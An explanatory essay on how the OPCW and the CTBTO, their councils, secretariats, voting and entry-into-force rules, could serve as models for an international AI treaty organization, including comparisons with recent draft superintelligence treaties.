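# The OPCW and the CTBTO as models for an AI treaty organization

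## What the OPCW and the CTBTO are, and why AI treaty designers cite them

Two arms-control treaties of the 1990s have international bodies to carry them out. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that its member states neither make nor keep chemical weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, monitors the world for nuclear explosions. Each has a standing international staff that checks whether governments are complying, while many arms-control treaties leave that work to the parties themselves.

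This is why people who want a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence have started to study the OPCW and the CTBTO. No such treaty exists, but if governments negotiated one, somebody would have to collect reports about data centres, inspect some of the centres and report the findings to diplomats. The two organizations have done similar work for about thirty years, the OPCW with chemical plants and the CTBTO with seismometers.

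### The two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Its members promise never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they already have. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but not for filling shells. With 193 parties, the convention covers nearly every state. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed. Members destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of agent, while OPCW inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023.

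The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, requires less. Parties may keep their nuclear weapons, but they may not carry out a nuclear explosion of any size, even for a civilian purpose such as digging a canal, and they must prevent nuclear explosions wherever they have jurisdiction. Washington and Moscow had negotiated over a comprehensive ban decades earlier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sums up the gap between them in early 1963 by the number of on-site inspections each would accept per year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground testing, and the full ban took another 33 years to write.

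By 2025, 187 states had signed the CTBT and 178 had ratified it. It is still not in force because 44 states named in the treaty must all ratify it first, and several have not.

The two organizations have very different legal positions, which affects almost every comparison between them. The OPCW's treaty is in force. A member that shuts out its inspectors breaks international law, and the other members can vote to take away some of its rights, as they did with Syria in 2021. The CTBTO's treaty is not yet in force, so since 1996 it has worked as a Preparatory Commission, an interim body of signatory states that builds a treaty organization before the treaty takes effect. It already runs most of the planned International Monitoring System (IMS), a network of 337 stations and laboratories that detect the shock waves, sound and radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion. Its stations detected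 all six North Korean tests. But it cannot send inspectors to the source of a suspicious signal, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only after entry into force.

### Three organs and a chain of reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both provide for a Conference of the States Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The OPCW has all three. At the CTBTO, a Preparatory Commission and a Provisional Technical Secretariat do the work of the Conference and the Technical Secretariat, and there is no Executive Council.

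| Organ | Its job | At the OPCW | At the CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of the States Parties | All members, meeting yearly; the highest organ, which settles policy and budget | In session every year since 1997 | The Preparatory Commission's plenary of signatory states stands in for it |
| Executive Council | A smaller elected body that supervises the staff between Conferences and takes up doubts about a member's conduct | 41 members | None until the treaty is in force; 51 seats planned |
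| Technical Secretariat | The permanent staff who collect reports, run monitoring and carry out inspections | At work since 1997 | A Provisional Technical Secretariat, also at work since 1997 |

Much of the information these organs use starts with firms. The CWC's three Schedules rank chemicals by danger and by how much civil industry uses them. A firm that makes a scheduled chemical has no direct obligation to the OPCW, because treaties bind states. Its government has to pass a law that makes the firm report, and set up a National Authority to gather those reports and deal with the OPCW. The National Authority combines them into a declaration, the state's formal account of its relevant sites and activities, and sends it to the Technical Secretariat. Secretariat staff check the declaration, pick sites and send inspectors. If something looks wrong, they ask the state to clear it up. If it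 can't or won't, the Director-General takes the matter to the Executive Council, which can press the state, pass the case to the Conference or, when the matter is grave and urgent, go straight to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

Under the CTBT, much of the information instead goes from the organization to governments. Monitoring stations send signals to the CTBTO in Vienna, which processes them and sends data to member governments. Each government then judges for itself whether the signals came from a nuclear explosion or an earthquake.

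For AI, the problem is the first link of the OPCW's chain. In March 2026 the OPCW published a report on how AI bears on the CWC, noting that software for molecular modelling and synthesis planning already lets researchers find chemical pathways faster and with less expertise. The OPCW wants AI companies to engage with it but, as Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* points out, it can't compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review. Only the United States could do that, by law. An AI treaty secretariat on the same plan would know only what the National Authorities told it and what its own inspectors managed to see.

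### What an AI treaty would count

Chemical inspectors measure in tonnes, and the closest equivalent in AI is the amount of computation. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer feeds in text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the model's predictions. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

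These runs take place on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H200, which Washington allows some Chinese buyers under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs 10^10 chip-seconds, or more than three hundred years on one chip. Ten thousand chips would take a little under twelve days if they never waited for data, but they wait a good deal, so a month is more realistic. Treaty designers keep coming back to the chips because that many of them need a large building, a great deal of electricity and a purchase order that somebody can trace.

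That does not necessarily make AI easy to inspect. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, borrows two tests from the arms-control scholars Vaynman and Volpe: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Biotechnology does badly on both, since the same fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley places frontier computing "uneasily" between the earlier cases. The chips are physical and bulky, but banks and film studios use the same racks.

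*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban the development of superintelligence. It cites as precedents the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the protocol that outlawed blinding laser weapons, a rare case of states prohibiting a technology early. Under *Article VII*, an international agency would verify how the parties use their chips, with methods that vary by cluster depending on how likely AI work is there and how sensitive the site is for national security. One method is to restrict the numerical precision at which chips may operate, so that inspectors can tell AI work from other computing.

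In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes shared standards with capability thresholds and says perplexity is the most promising basis for them, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. It is arguably closer than FLOP to what people worry about, because two training runs of equal size can produce models of very different ability. But it is much harder to check from outside. A satellite can photograph a data centre, whereas a perplexity score requires someone to run the test on the model itself and others to trust whoever ran it.

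### Who has drawn on these bodies for AI

The fullest comparison is *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which covers five security arrangements for technologies with both civil and military uses: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports, and the Biological Weapons Convention. It describes each one's purpose, powers and governance, and what happened when a state broke the rules or came under suspicion.

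The paper's first lesson is that verification is essential. It contrasts the IAEA and the OPCW, which have inspectors, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none and which the Soviet Union violated in secret until defectors exposed the programme. The lesson is probably right, but the cases support it less clearly than the summary suggests. In the paper's account of Iran, an opposition group revealed the nuclear programme in 2002, and the IAEA inspected it and found a violation afterwards. In both cases, people other than inspectors first exposed the programme. The IAEA added an official finding, which it then took to the Security Council.

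International agreements tend to give extra weight to states with advanced capabilities while keeping some regional balance, and the authors expect an AI body to need the same compromise. More openness improves verification but puts trade and state secrets at risk, and the United States rejected a verification proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention for that reason. Agreements also have to keep up with technical change, which for AI would require strong expertise within the governing bodies. They attract members by sharing benefits, as the OPCW does by supporting peaceful chemistry.

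Three of the five cases of rule-breaking involve Moscow: the secret Soviet weapons programme, the halt to inspections under New START, and the accusation that Russia blocked updates to the Wassenaar control lists. This is sobering because an AI treaty would need the few states with the most advanced AI as members, and those are the states that others find hardest to compel. The paper also leaves out the CTBTO, which is a pity because it is the obvious example of monitoring from a distance and of a verification body that has run for decades without its treaty being in force.

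Wasil returned to the subject in Lawfare, a site for legal and security analysis, where he asked whether an "IAEA for AI", an idea OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has helped to popularise, is desirable. He considered the IAEA alongside the "similarly structured" OPCW and concluded that such institutions serve an important function but have limitations that AI planners should weigh. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala, compares the OPCW with the IAEA and the American and Soviet missile inspectors of the 1980s, and suggests a hybrid.

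Ahmet Üzümcü was Director-General of the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, and the organization won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013. In September 2026, he and Mary Robinson, the former President of Ireland, wrote an opinion article for TIME. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü had already backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, calling it a "vital common interest" to keep AI from doing irreversible damage. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Robinson had called for binding rules in place of voluntary deals between companies and a handful of states, speaking for The Elders, a group of former leaders. The article is advocacy, and Üzümcü may well favor the kind of institution he ran, but he also has experience making one work.

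The law scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A day later, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they added that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The first claim depends on the second, because restraint is a poor choice for a government that can't tell whether its rival is also holding back. An inspectorate exists to give governments that information.

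[Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, from the UN Foundation's newsletter, questions the whole family of models because governments tightly restricted nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI is already part of daily life, as aviation is. It recommends the UN's aviation agency as a better model. The objection is fair for the IAEA and, to a degree, for the CTBTO. It is weaker against the OPCW, because chemistry was also everywhere when negotiators wrote the CWC, and they built the treaty around factories that would go on making solvents and dyes.

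### Where AI diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, governments have produced declarations, a bilateral dialogue and many proposals, but no AI treaty of the kind these writers have in mind.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in late September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US,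 China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about how far the two countries differ. After Trump met Xi Jinping in China that month, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

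Progress elsewhere was slow in November. On the 16th the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes as a commitment to protect the technologies, infrastructure and supply chains behind AI. On the 21st a UN-backed conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject that diplomats have discussed since 2013, ended without binding rules. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The talks require consensus among the 128 parties to a conventional-weapons treaty, so any one of them can block a deal.

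At the UN General Assembly in September, Türkiye proposed a convention on AI, Singapore proposed a framework convention, and Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting. The proposal nearest to an OPCW came from Finland and Norway, though accounts of it differ. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, says it includes an international agency to oversee frontier AI. [Re]Group Playbook says only that it urges countries to explore whether they need a new institution. The differences among the proposals reflect a disagreement about what makes AI dangerous, which Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, finds sharpest between developed and developing countries. The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according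 to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI and have interviewed arms-control negotiators, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a US-China treaty is a "non-starter" because it would need the Senate's consent. The Senate approved the CWC by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 but rejected the CTBT two years later, so the two treaties give that argument mixed support. The brothers instead expect an AI accident to kill many people and the two presidents to then make a direct deal to stop, without the technology to verify China's compliance, which Jeremie Harris says does not exist today. Such a deal would also lack trained inspectors unless some governments had started training them beforehand, as the CTBT's signatories did.

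## Dividing power between members, council and secretariat

However an AI agreement is negotiated, someone has to direct its inspectors. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every member has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which elects the Executive Council. No member has a veto in either body. The Conference formally ranks above the council, but Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, considers the council more important politically because the hardest decisions about suspected violators reach it first.

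### Who sits on the council

OPCW council members serve for two years. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and some of these go "as a rule" to the states with the largest chemical industries in the region, based on published data.

| Region | Seats | Of these, for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
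| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, in turn | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The size of a state's chemical industry decides 16 of the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council. States with many chemical plants receive many of the inspections, so they had an obvious interest in a permanent say over the inspectors. But the Chemical Weapons Convention applies this criterion only "as a rule", requires each region to consider "other regional factors" as well, and doesn't name any country for these seats.

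The council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, to make a decision of substance, so 14 members can block one by voting no or abstaining. If the Conference can't reach consensus on such a decision, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours to keep trying. After that, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, so abstentions don't count. In practice, the council generally works by consensus, according to the organization's page on its *Executive Council*.

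The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would create a larger council on the same pattern, with 51 members and the same two-thirds rule, so 34 votes would carry a decision. Africa would have 10 seats, Eastern Europe 7, Latin America and the Caribbean 9, the Middle East and South Asia 7, North America and Western Europe 10, and South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East 8. At least a third of each region's seats would go to states with relevant nuclear capabilities. The regions may also consider how many monitoring stations a state hosts, how much it knows about the technology and how much it pays into the budget. One seat per region would rotate so that small countries get a turn. These criteria are untested, but they are more interesting for an AI treaty than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because they let a state earn a seat by helping with verification as well as by having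 a lot to verify.

### What the Director-General may do alone

The Conference appoints the OPCW's Director-General on the council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. The Director-General's discretion is mostly over internal matters. He or she hires the staff, organizes the secretariat, picks independent scientists for an advisory board after consulting the members, and can set up temporary expert groups. The secretariat carries out the inspections that the convention provides for, but the council must approve any agreement with a state about how they will be done, and the Conference must adopt the budget. Unresolved doubts about a state's compliance go to the council, and the secretariat has no power to punish anyone.

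These limits are somewhat flexible. Findlay points out that it was the Director-General, then Ahmet Üzümcü, who decided in 2014 to send a fact-finding mission to Syria, with Syria's agreement, after reports of chemical attacks there.

Two paragraphs in Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention are meant to protect the OPCW's secretariat from political pressure. Paragraph 46 forbids the Director-General and the staff to take instructions from any government, and paragraph 47 forbids governments to try to influence them. But Article VIII has no procedure for dismissing a Director-General, which had little practical importance until 2002, when member states voted to remove José Bustani.

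### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. In 2000 the members reappointed him early for a second term beginning the following year. By the start of 2002 the United States wanted him removed, and American officials accused him of mismanaging the organization. Bustani said the reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was building its case for war.

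In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in the director-general, José Bustani. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and eighteen abstained, leaving the motion eleven votes short. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties in April, where 48 states voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. The Conference requires two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so the motion passed with the support of about a third of the 145 member states. The council's rule requires two-thirds of all members, which would have meant 97 votes in the Conference.

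Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for the OPCW and many other international bodies. The tribunal ruled in his favour in July 2003, a year after Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had taken over as head of the OPCW. It reasoned that if members could dismiss the head of an organization whenever they lost confidence in him, every official would be open to political pressure. It called the independence of international civil servants "an essential guarantee" for both the organizations and the officials, and it awarded Bustani damages.

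Findlay does not decide whether this was political interference or a fair dismissal for incompetence, and the tribunal didn't settle whether Bustani was a good manager. Findlay concludes that a secretariat must not lose the complete confidence of a major power, especially one that pays a large part of the budget. He quotes Ralf Trapp, a chemical weapons expert, who wrote that the OPCW had "barely survived" a political and financial crisis. The ruling seems to have given later Directors-General less protection than its language suggests, since it came more than a year after the vote and awarded Bustani compensation without reinstating him.

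Appointments can also go smoothly. In November 2025, the Conference appointed Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland as Director-General by consensus, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*. She took office in July 2026 and is the first woman in the post.

### How Russia lost its seat

Findlay wrote in 2020 that negotiators had "artfully defined" the membership categories for councils like the OPCW's so that the most powerful states would always be on them. In 2023, however, Russia lost the seat it had held throughout the OPCW's history. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023), Russia came last when it competed with Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania for three Eastern European seats. It has stood every year since and lost every time, by a wider margin.

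| Vote | Seats | Elected | Russia's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 3 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65 |
| November 2024 | 2 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | 3 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| 24 November 2026 | 2 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

Most of these totals come from the Russian state agency TASS, most recently from *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Ukraine's figure for 2025 comes from its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, quoted in *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. In 2023 Russia was one vote short of the 66 it needed. The Slovenian government's *Slovenia elected to the Executive Council* (2025) lists Armenia as the fifth candidate in 2025.

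A regional group can avoid a contested vote in the Conference by agreeing on a "clean slate", with exactly as many candidates as seats. The Eastern European group could not agree on one in 2025, so the whole membership chose. The convention reserves one of the group's seats for the country with the region's biggest chemical industry, and Russia says that seat is plainly its own. Before the 2023 vote, a Russian deputy industry minister told the Conference that almost 37% of the Eastern European plants open to OPCW inspection were Russian, TASS reported. But when the whole membership votes, delegates from Africa or Latin America don't have to give any weight to the size of a country's chemical industry.

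Russia's legal argument has some merit. Article VIII has the Conference elect the council, but it also has the states of each region "designate" their members, and a vote by the whole Conference leaves the region with a fairly small role. However, "as a rule" can't mean "always", and the convention doesn't say what happens if a region fails to agree. The members evidently see a problem, since the agenda for the 2025 Conference (OPCW, 2025) lists a working group on how the organization applies its election rules.

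The case against giving Russia a seat was based on its conduct. According to the German account, many states at the 2025 Conference expressed grave concern about Russia's use of riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat* reports that, after the 2026 vote, Sybiha argued that a state which systematically breaks the convention cannot oversee it. Moscow attributes the results to pressure. In 2023 its foreign ministry complained that Lithuania had entered the race at the last moment to take votes from Russia, according to TASS.

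TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* reports two further complaints that Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, made in 2026. He called the voting formula unfair because it forced Russia and its supporters to vote for their rivals. He seems to mean that every ballot had to name as many candidates as there were vacancies, which would fit the totals, since 274 votes make exactly 137 ballots with two names each. He also said that countries with shared military interests now hold more than a third of the council, which is roughly right. On the OPCW's list for 2024–25, 13 of the 41 members belonged to NATO, and counting Ukraine would make 14. Fourteen states can block a decision of substance but need another 14 to pass one, so the council still can't pass one without votes from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

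In formal terms, losing its council seat deprived Russia of one vote in 41 and a member's part in the council's debates. Russia keeps its vote in the Conference, because Article VIII doesn't allow the members to expel anyone. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024), a hawkish Washington think tank, praises the OPCW's rules for letting strong majorities overcome obstruction, but it also observes that Russian obstruction had eased in 2022 and 2023, possibly because Moscow wanted to protect its seat. If that's correct, the threat of losing the seat had restrained Russia somewhat, and the members lost that leverage by carrying out the threat.

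The dispute over council seats will probably spread. In November 2026 the Asian group was asking for more seats (TASS, *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy*), and Moscow said it was ready to discuss this. Article VIII lets the Conference review the council's composition once members have finished destroying their weapons and weapons plants, if a majority of the council requests it. The last declared stockpiles have been destroyed, so a council majority can arguably request that review now.

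### Two designs for an AI council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Two draft agreements from people close to MIRI divide power very differently.

The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, copies the OPCW's three organs and their names. Its International Superintelligence Agency would have a conference where each party has one vote, a secretariat under a Director-General, and an Executive Council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the conference would elect the other ten members by region for two-year terms. No member would have a veto. Appointing or recalling the Director-General would take a two-thirds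 majority, and most other decisions a simple majority. The quorum would be ten, so six votes could be enough to change the size of training run that the treaty bans.

This would fix the weakness that Russia's defeats exposed, because a great power would be sure of its seat but unable to stop the others from acting. But being a victor of 1945 is a poor measure of a country's importance in AI. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, would have to win an election, while Britain and France would not. The drafters copied the OPCW's organs but left out its industry seats, which would have been the most suitable part for AI. Washington and Beijing also seem unlikely to accept that eight other governments could outvote them on their most valuable industry. Both accept majority voting at the OPCW, but they had less to lose from limits on nerve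 gas.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025, proposes an agreement with no conference of members. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General, acting only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how their owners use them and propose changes to the rules, and either government could veto its decisions. Other states could join the agreement, and the council could invite some of them to take part in debates and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote unless the council made them full members. According to the paper, the council might grant full membership to states with particular power over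 AI development. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, says the council would "initially and perhaps ultimately" include only the United States and China.

The paper argues that voting power should reflect the fact that no AI agreement can work today without both countries, and that an agreement with fewer parties is quicker to change. Each of the two would also keep verifying the other with its own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust an international body with its security. The technical body would do only the jobs that need a single office. The paper cites as precedents the American and Soviet missile treaties, under which the two sides checked each other.

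The early history of the OPCW partly supports the paper's argument about speed. Findlay describes a "culture of deferral" in its first years and a council whose attempts to micromanage the secretariat helped cause a financial crisis four years after the founding. A council of 41 can be slow, but a council of two rivals can be slower, because the old rule stands if they disagree. By the paper's estimate, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A limit that nobody updates therefore gets weaker, and either government could cause this by withholding its agreement.

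The loss of the conference looks more serious. At the OPCW, the conference has repeatedly been the way around a reluctant minority. Its removal of Bustani after the council had declined to remove him does not count in its favour, but in June 2018 it also gave the secretariat the power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, over Russia's objections. Nothing like that could happen to the United States or China under the November draft, because a finding against either would need its own consent. The draft more or less accepts this. It relies on each of the two countries watching the other and being free to respond, while the shared body collects facts and manages everybody else. That is a reasonable way to run a bilateral deal, but the OPCW is a poor model for it. The draft also says its council emulates the IAEA's board of governors, but the comparison doesn't hold up because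 that board has 35 members, gives nobody a veto, and has voted on Iran's nuclear programme despite disagreement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each party the right to serve on the council in rotation. Under the November draft, by contrast, a country such as South Korea would open its data centres to monitoring and accept limits on research with no vote on any of it. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway because of the two leaders' influence and the offer of access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions for some of the reluctant. They may be right about many states, but they are seeking global coverage without offering a vote, which diplomats usually ask for first.

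Both drafts would let the Director-General change the limits on training and restricted research immediately when delay would be a security risk, and the change would stand for thirty days before the council had to approve it. No head of the OPCW has had such a power. Someone who used it would make enemies quickly, so the rules on dismissal deserve more thought than they get. The book's treaty would let two-thirds of the council recall the Director-General. The November draft would also let the council do so, presumably by consensus, in which case the United States could not have removed someone like Bustani without China's agreement. Neither draft's article on institutions limits the grounds for recall, provides for an appeal, or repeats the OPCW's ban on taking instructions from governments. That ban didn't save Bustani's job, though, so a treaty that copies it should also define the grounds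 for dismissal and let a tribunal hear the case before the Director-General has to leave.

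## Running the organization before the treaty is in force

A council and an inspectorate can't use their treaty powers until the treaty is in force, and that depends on ratification. A government that signs a treaty announces that it means to join. When it ratifies, usually after a vote in its legislature, it accepts the obligations. Negotiators have to settle how many ratifications will bring the treaty into force, and whether it matters which countries they come from. The CWC and the CTBT have opposite rules on this. As a result, the OPCW has carried out thousands of inspections and the CTBTO has never carried out a real one.

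### Any 65 states, or a list of 44

The CWC needed ratification by any 65 states to enter into force. Article XXI set the date at 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after the convention opened for signature. Hungary provided the 65th on 31 October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. SIPRI (1997), the Stockholm peace research institute, called that date unique in the history of arms control.

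Neither the United States nor Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles, was among the first 65 states to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. Washington therefore had a deadline, because the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. A state outside it would have no vote in the first Conference, no seat on the council and no inspectors on the staff, and members would have to stop trading some chemicals with that state. The Senate consented five days before the convention took effect, and Russia ratified in November. According to the Acronym Institute, 117 signatories came to the first Conference that May, but only the 80 that had ratified before 29 April could take part in its decisions.

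The CTBT cannot enter into force until all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified it, under Article XIV as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). To be listed, a state had to be a member on 18 June 1996 of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, and to have formally participated in that year's session. It also had to appear in one of two recent IAEA tables, one of power reactors and one of research reactors. The Conference had admitted 23 new members, including Israel and North Korea, the day before the cut-off, so both were listed. The reactor requirement also put states on the list that nobody suspected of wanting a bomb, such as Peru, Bangladesh and Zaire.

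Nine of the 44 ratifications the CTBT needs to enter into force are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga signed and ratified in July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but this did not bring the treaty closer to entering into force because Tonga is not one of the 44.

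States that want the CTBT in force cannot use the treaty's own procedure to shorten the list of 44 states that must ratify it first, because Article VII allows amendments only after entry into force. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) lists the 44-state rule among the disputes still open in the summer of 1996, when critics objected that it would endanger the treaty itself. The main argument for accepting the draft anyway was that even a legal norm with known weaknesses would help to stigmatise testing.

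Article XIV of the CTBT lets the states that have ratified hold a conference, which may decide by consensus on lawful ways to speed up the remaining ratifications. It has met every second year since 1999, with the other signatories invited as observers. The conference can appeal to the nine states whose ratification is still required, but it cannot waive that requirement. Mayhew and Höfter note in *Navigating the CTBTO* that disputes over the conference's rules of procedure have sometimes kept it from adopting even a declaration.

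### An interim body with no closing date

Signatories of both treaties set up a Preparatory Commission so that trained staff, equipment and rules would be ready when the treaty took effect. The Commission for the chemical weapons treaty began work in The Hague on 8 February 1993, less than a month after the convention opened for signature, according to Stock in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Four years later, the first Conference passed more than 70 decisions. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms-control treaties, reported that the Commission had already made most of them. The Commission closed at the end of that session, as its founding resolution provided.

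The CTBT's signatories included the same provision in CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), which they adopted on 19 November 1996. Their Commission also lasts until the first session of the Conference ends. The Conference cannot meet until the treaty enters into force, so the Commission has no closing date and has now been preparing for that for thirty years.

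The legal basis of the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission is a resolution adopted by the treaty's signatories, not the treaty itself. The resolution took effect on adoption, and the Commission opened its first session the next day. It has "standing as an international organization", which lets it sign agreements, hire staff and own equipment, and its host country must give it the usual privileges and immunities. It is not part of the United Nations, though the two have had a formal relationship agreement since 2000. A state joins the Commission by signing the treaty, so the United States, China and Israel are full members, each with a vote, although none of them has ratified it.

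The plenary of all signatories makes the decisions and usually meets twice a year. Working Group A handles budgets and administration in sessions of two or three days, attended mostly by diplomats already posted to Vienna. Working Group B handles verification, and its meetings last around ten days because governments send their seismologists and other technical experts. A separate group of financial specialists advises on the budget. Under its rules, the Commission seeks consensus and, if that fails, holds the same delayed two-thirds vote as the OPCW's Conference.

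The Provisional Technical Secretariat does the daily work under an Executive Secretary, currently Robert Floyd of Australia. It opened in Vienna in March 1997. Signatories pay for it through assessed dues on the UN's scale, and a signatory that hasn't paid within a year of being billed loses its vote. This is stricter than the treaty's own rule, which allows two full years of arrears.

### What the Commission can and cannot do

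The 1996 resolution required the Commission to have verification ready to operate when the treaty enters into force. It also allowed the Commission to fund the building of the monitoring network and to run it provisionally "as necessary" in the meantime. The permission to run the network provisionally has proved more important, because it gave the Commission a working network long before the treaty's entry into force.

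| Task | Now | After entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stations | Builds, certifies and runs them; 307 of 337 facilities certified by July 2026 | Runs the same network on a permanent footing |
| Data | Goes to the signatories | Goes to the states parties |
| On-site inspections | Drafts the manual, buys equipment, trains inspectors and holds exercises | The council can approve one with 30 of its 51 votes |
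| Doubts about a state's conduct | Signatories can hold an emergency meeting and look at the data | The council can ask the state to put things right by a deadline |
| Penalties | None | The Conference can suspend a state's rights or recommend collective measures; it can also take the case to the UN |

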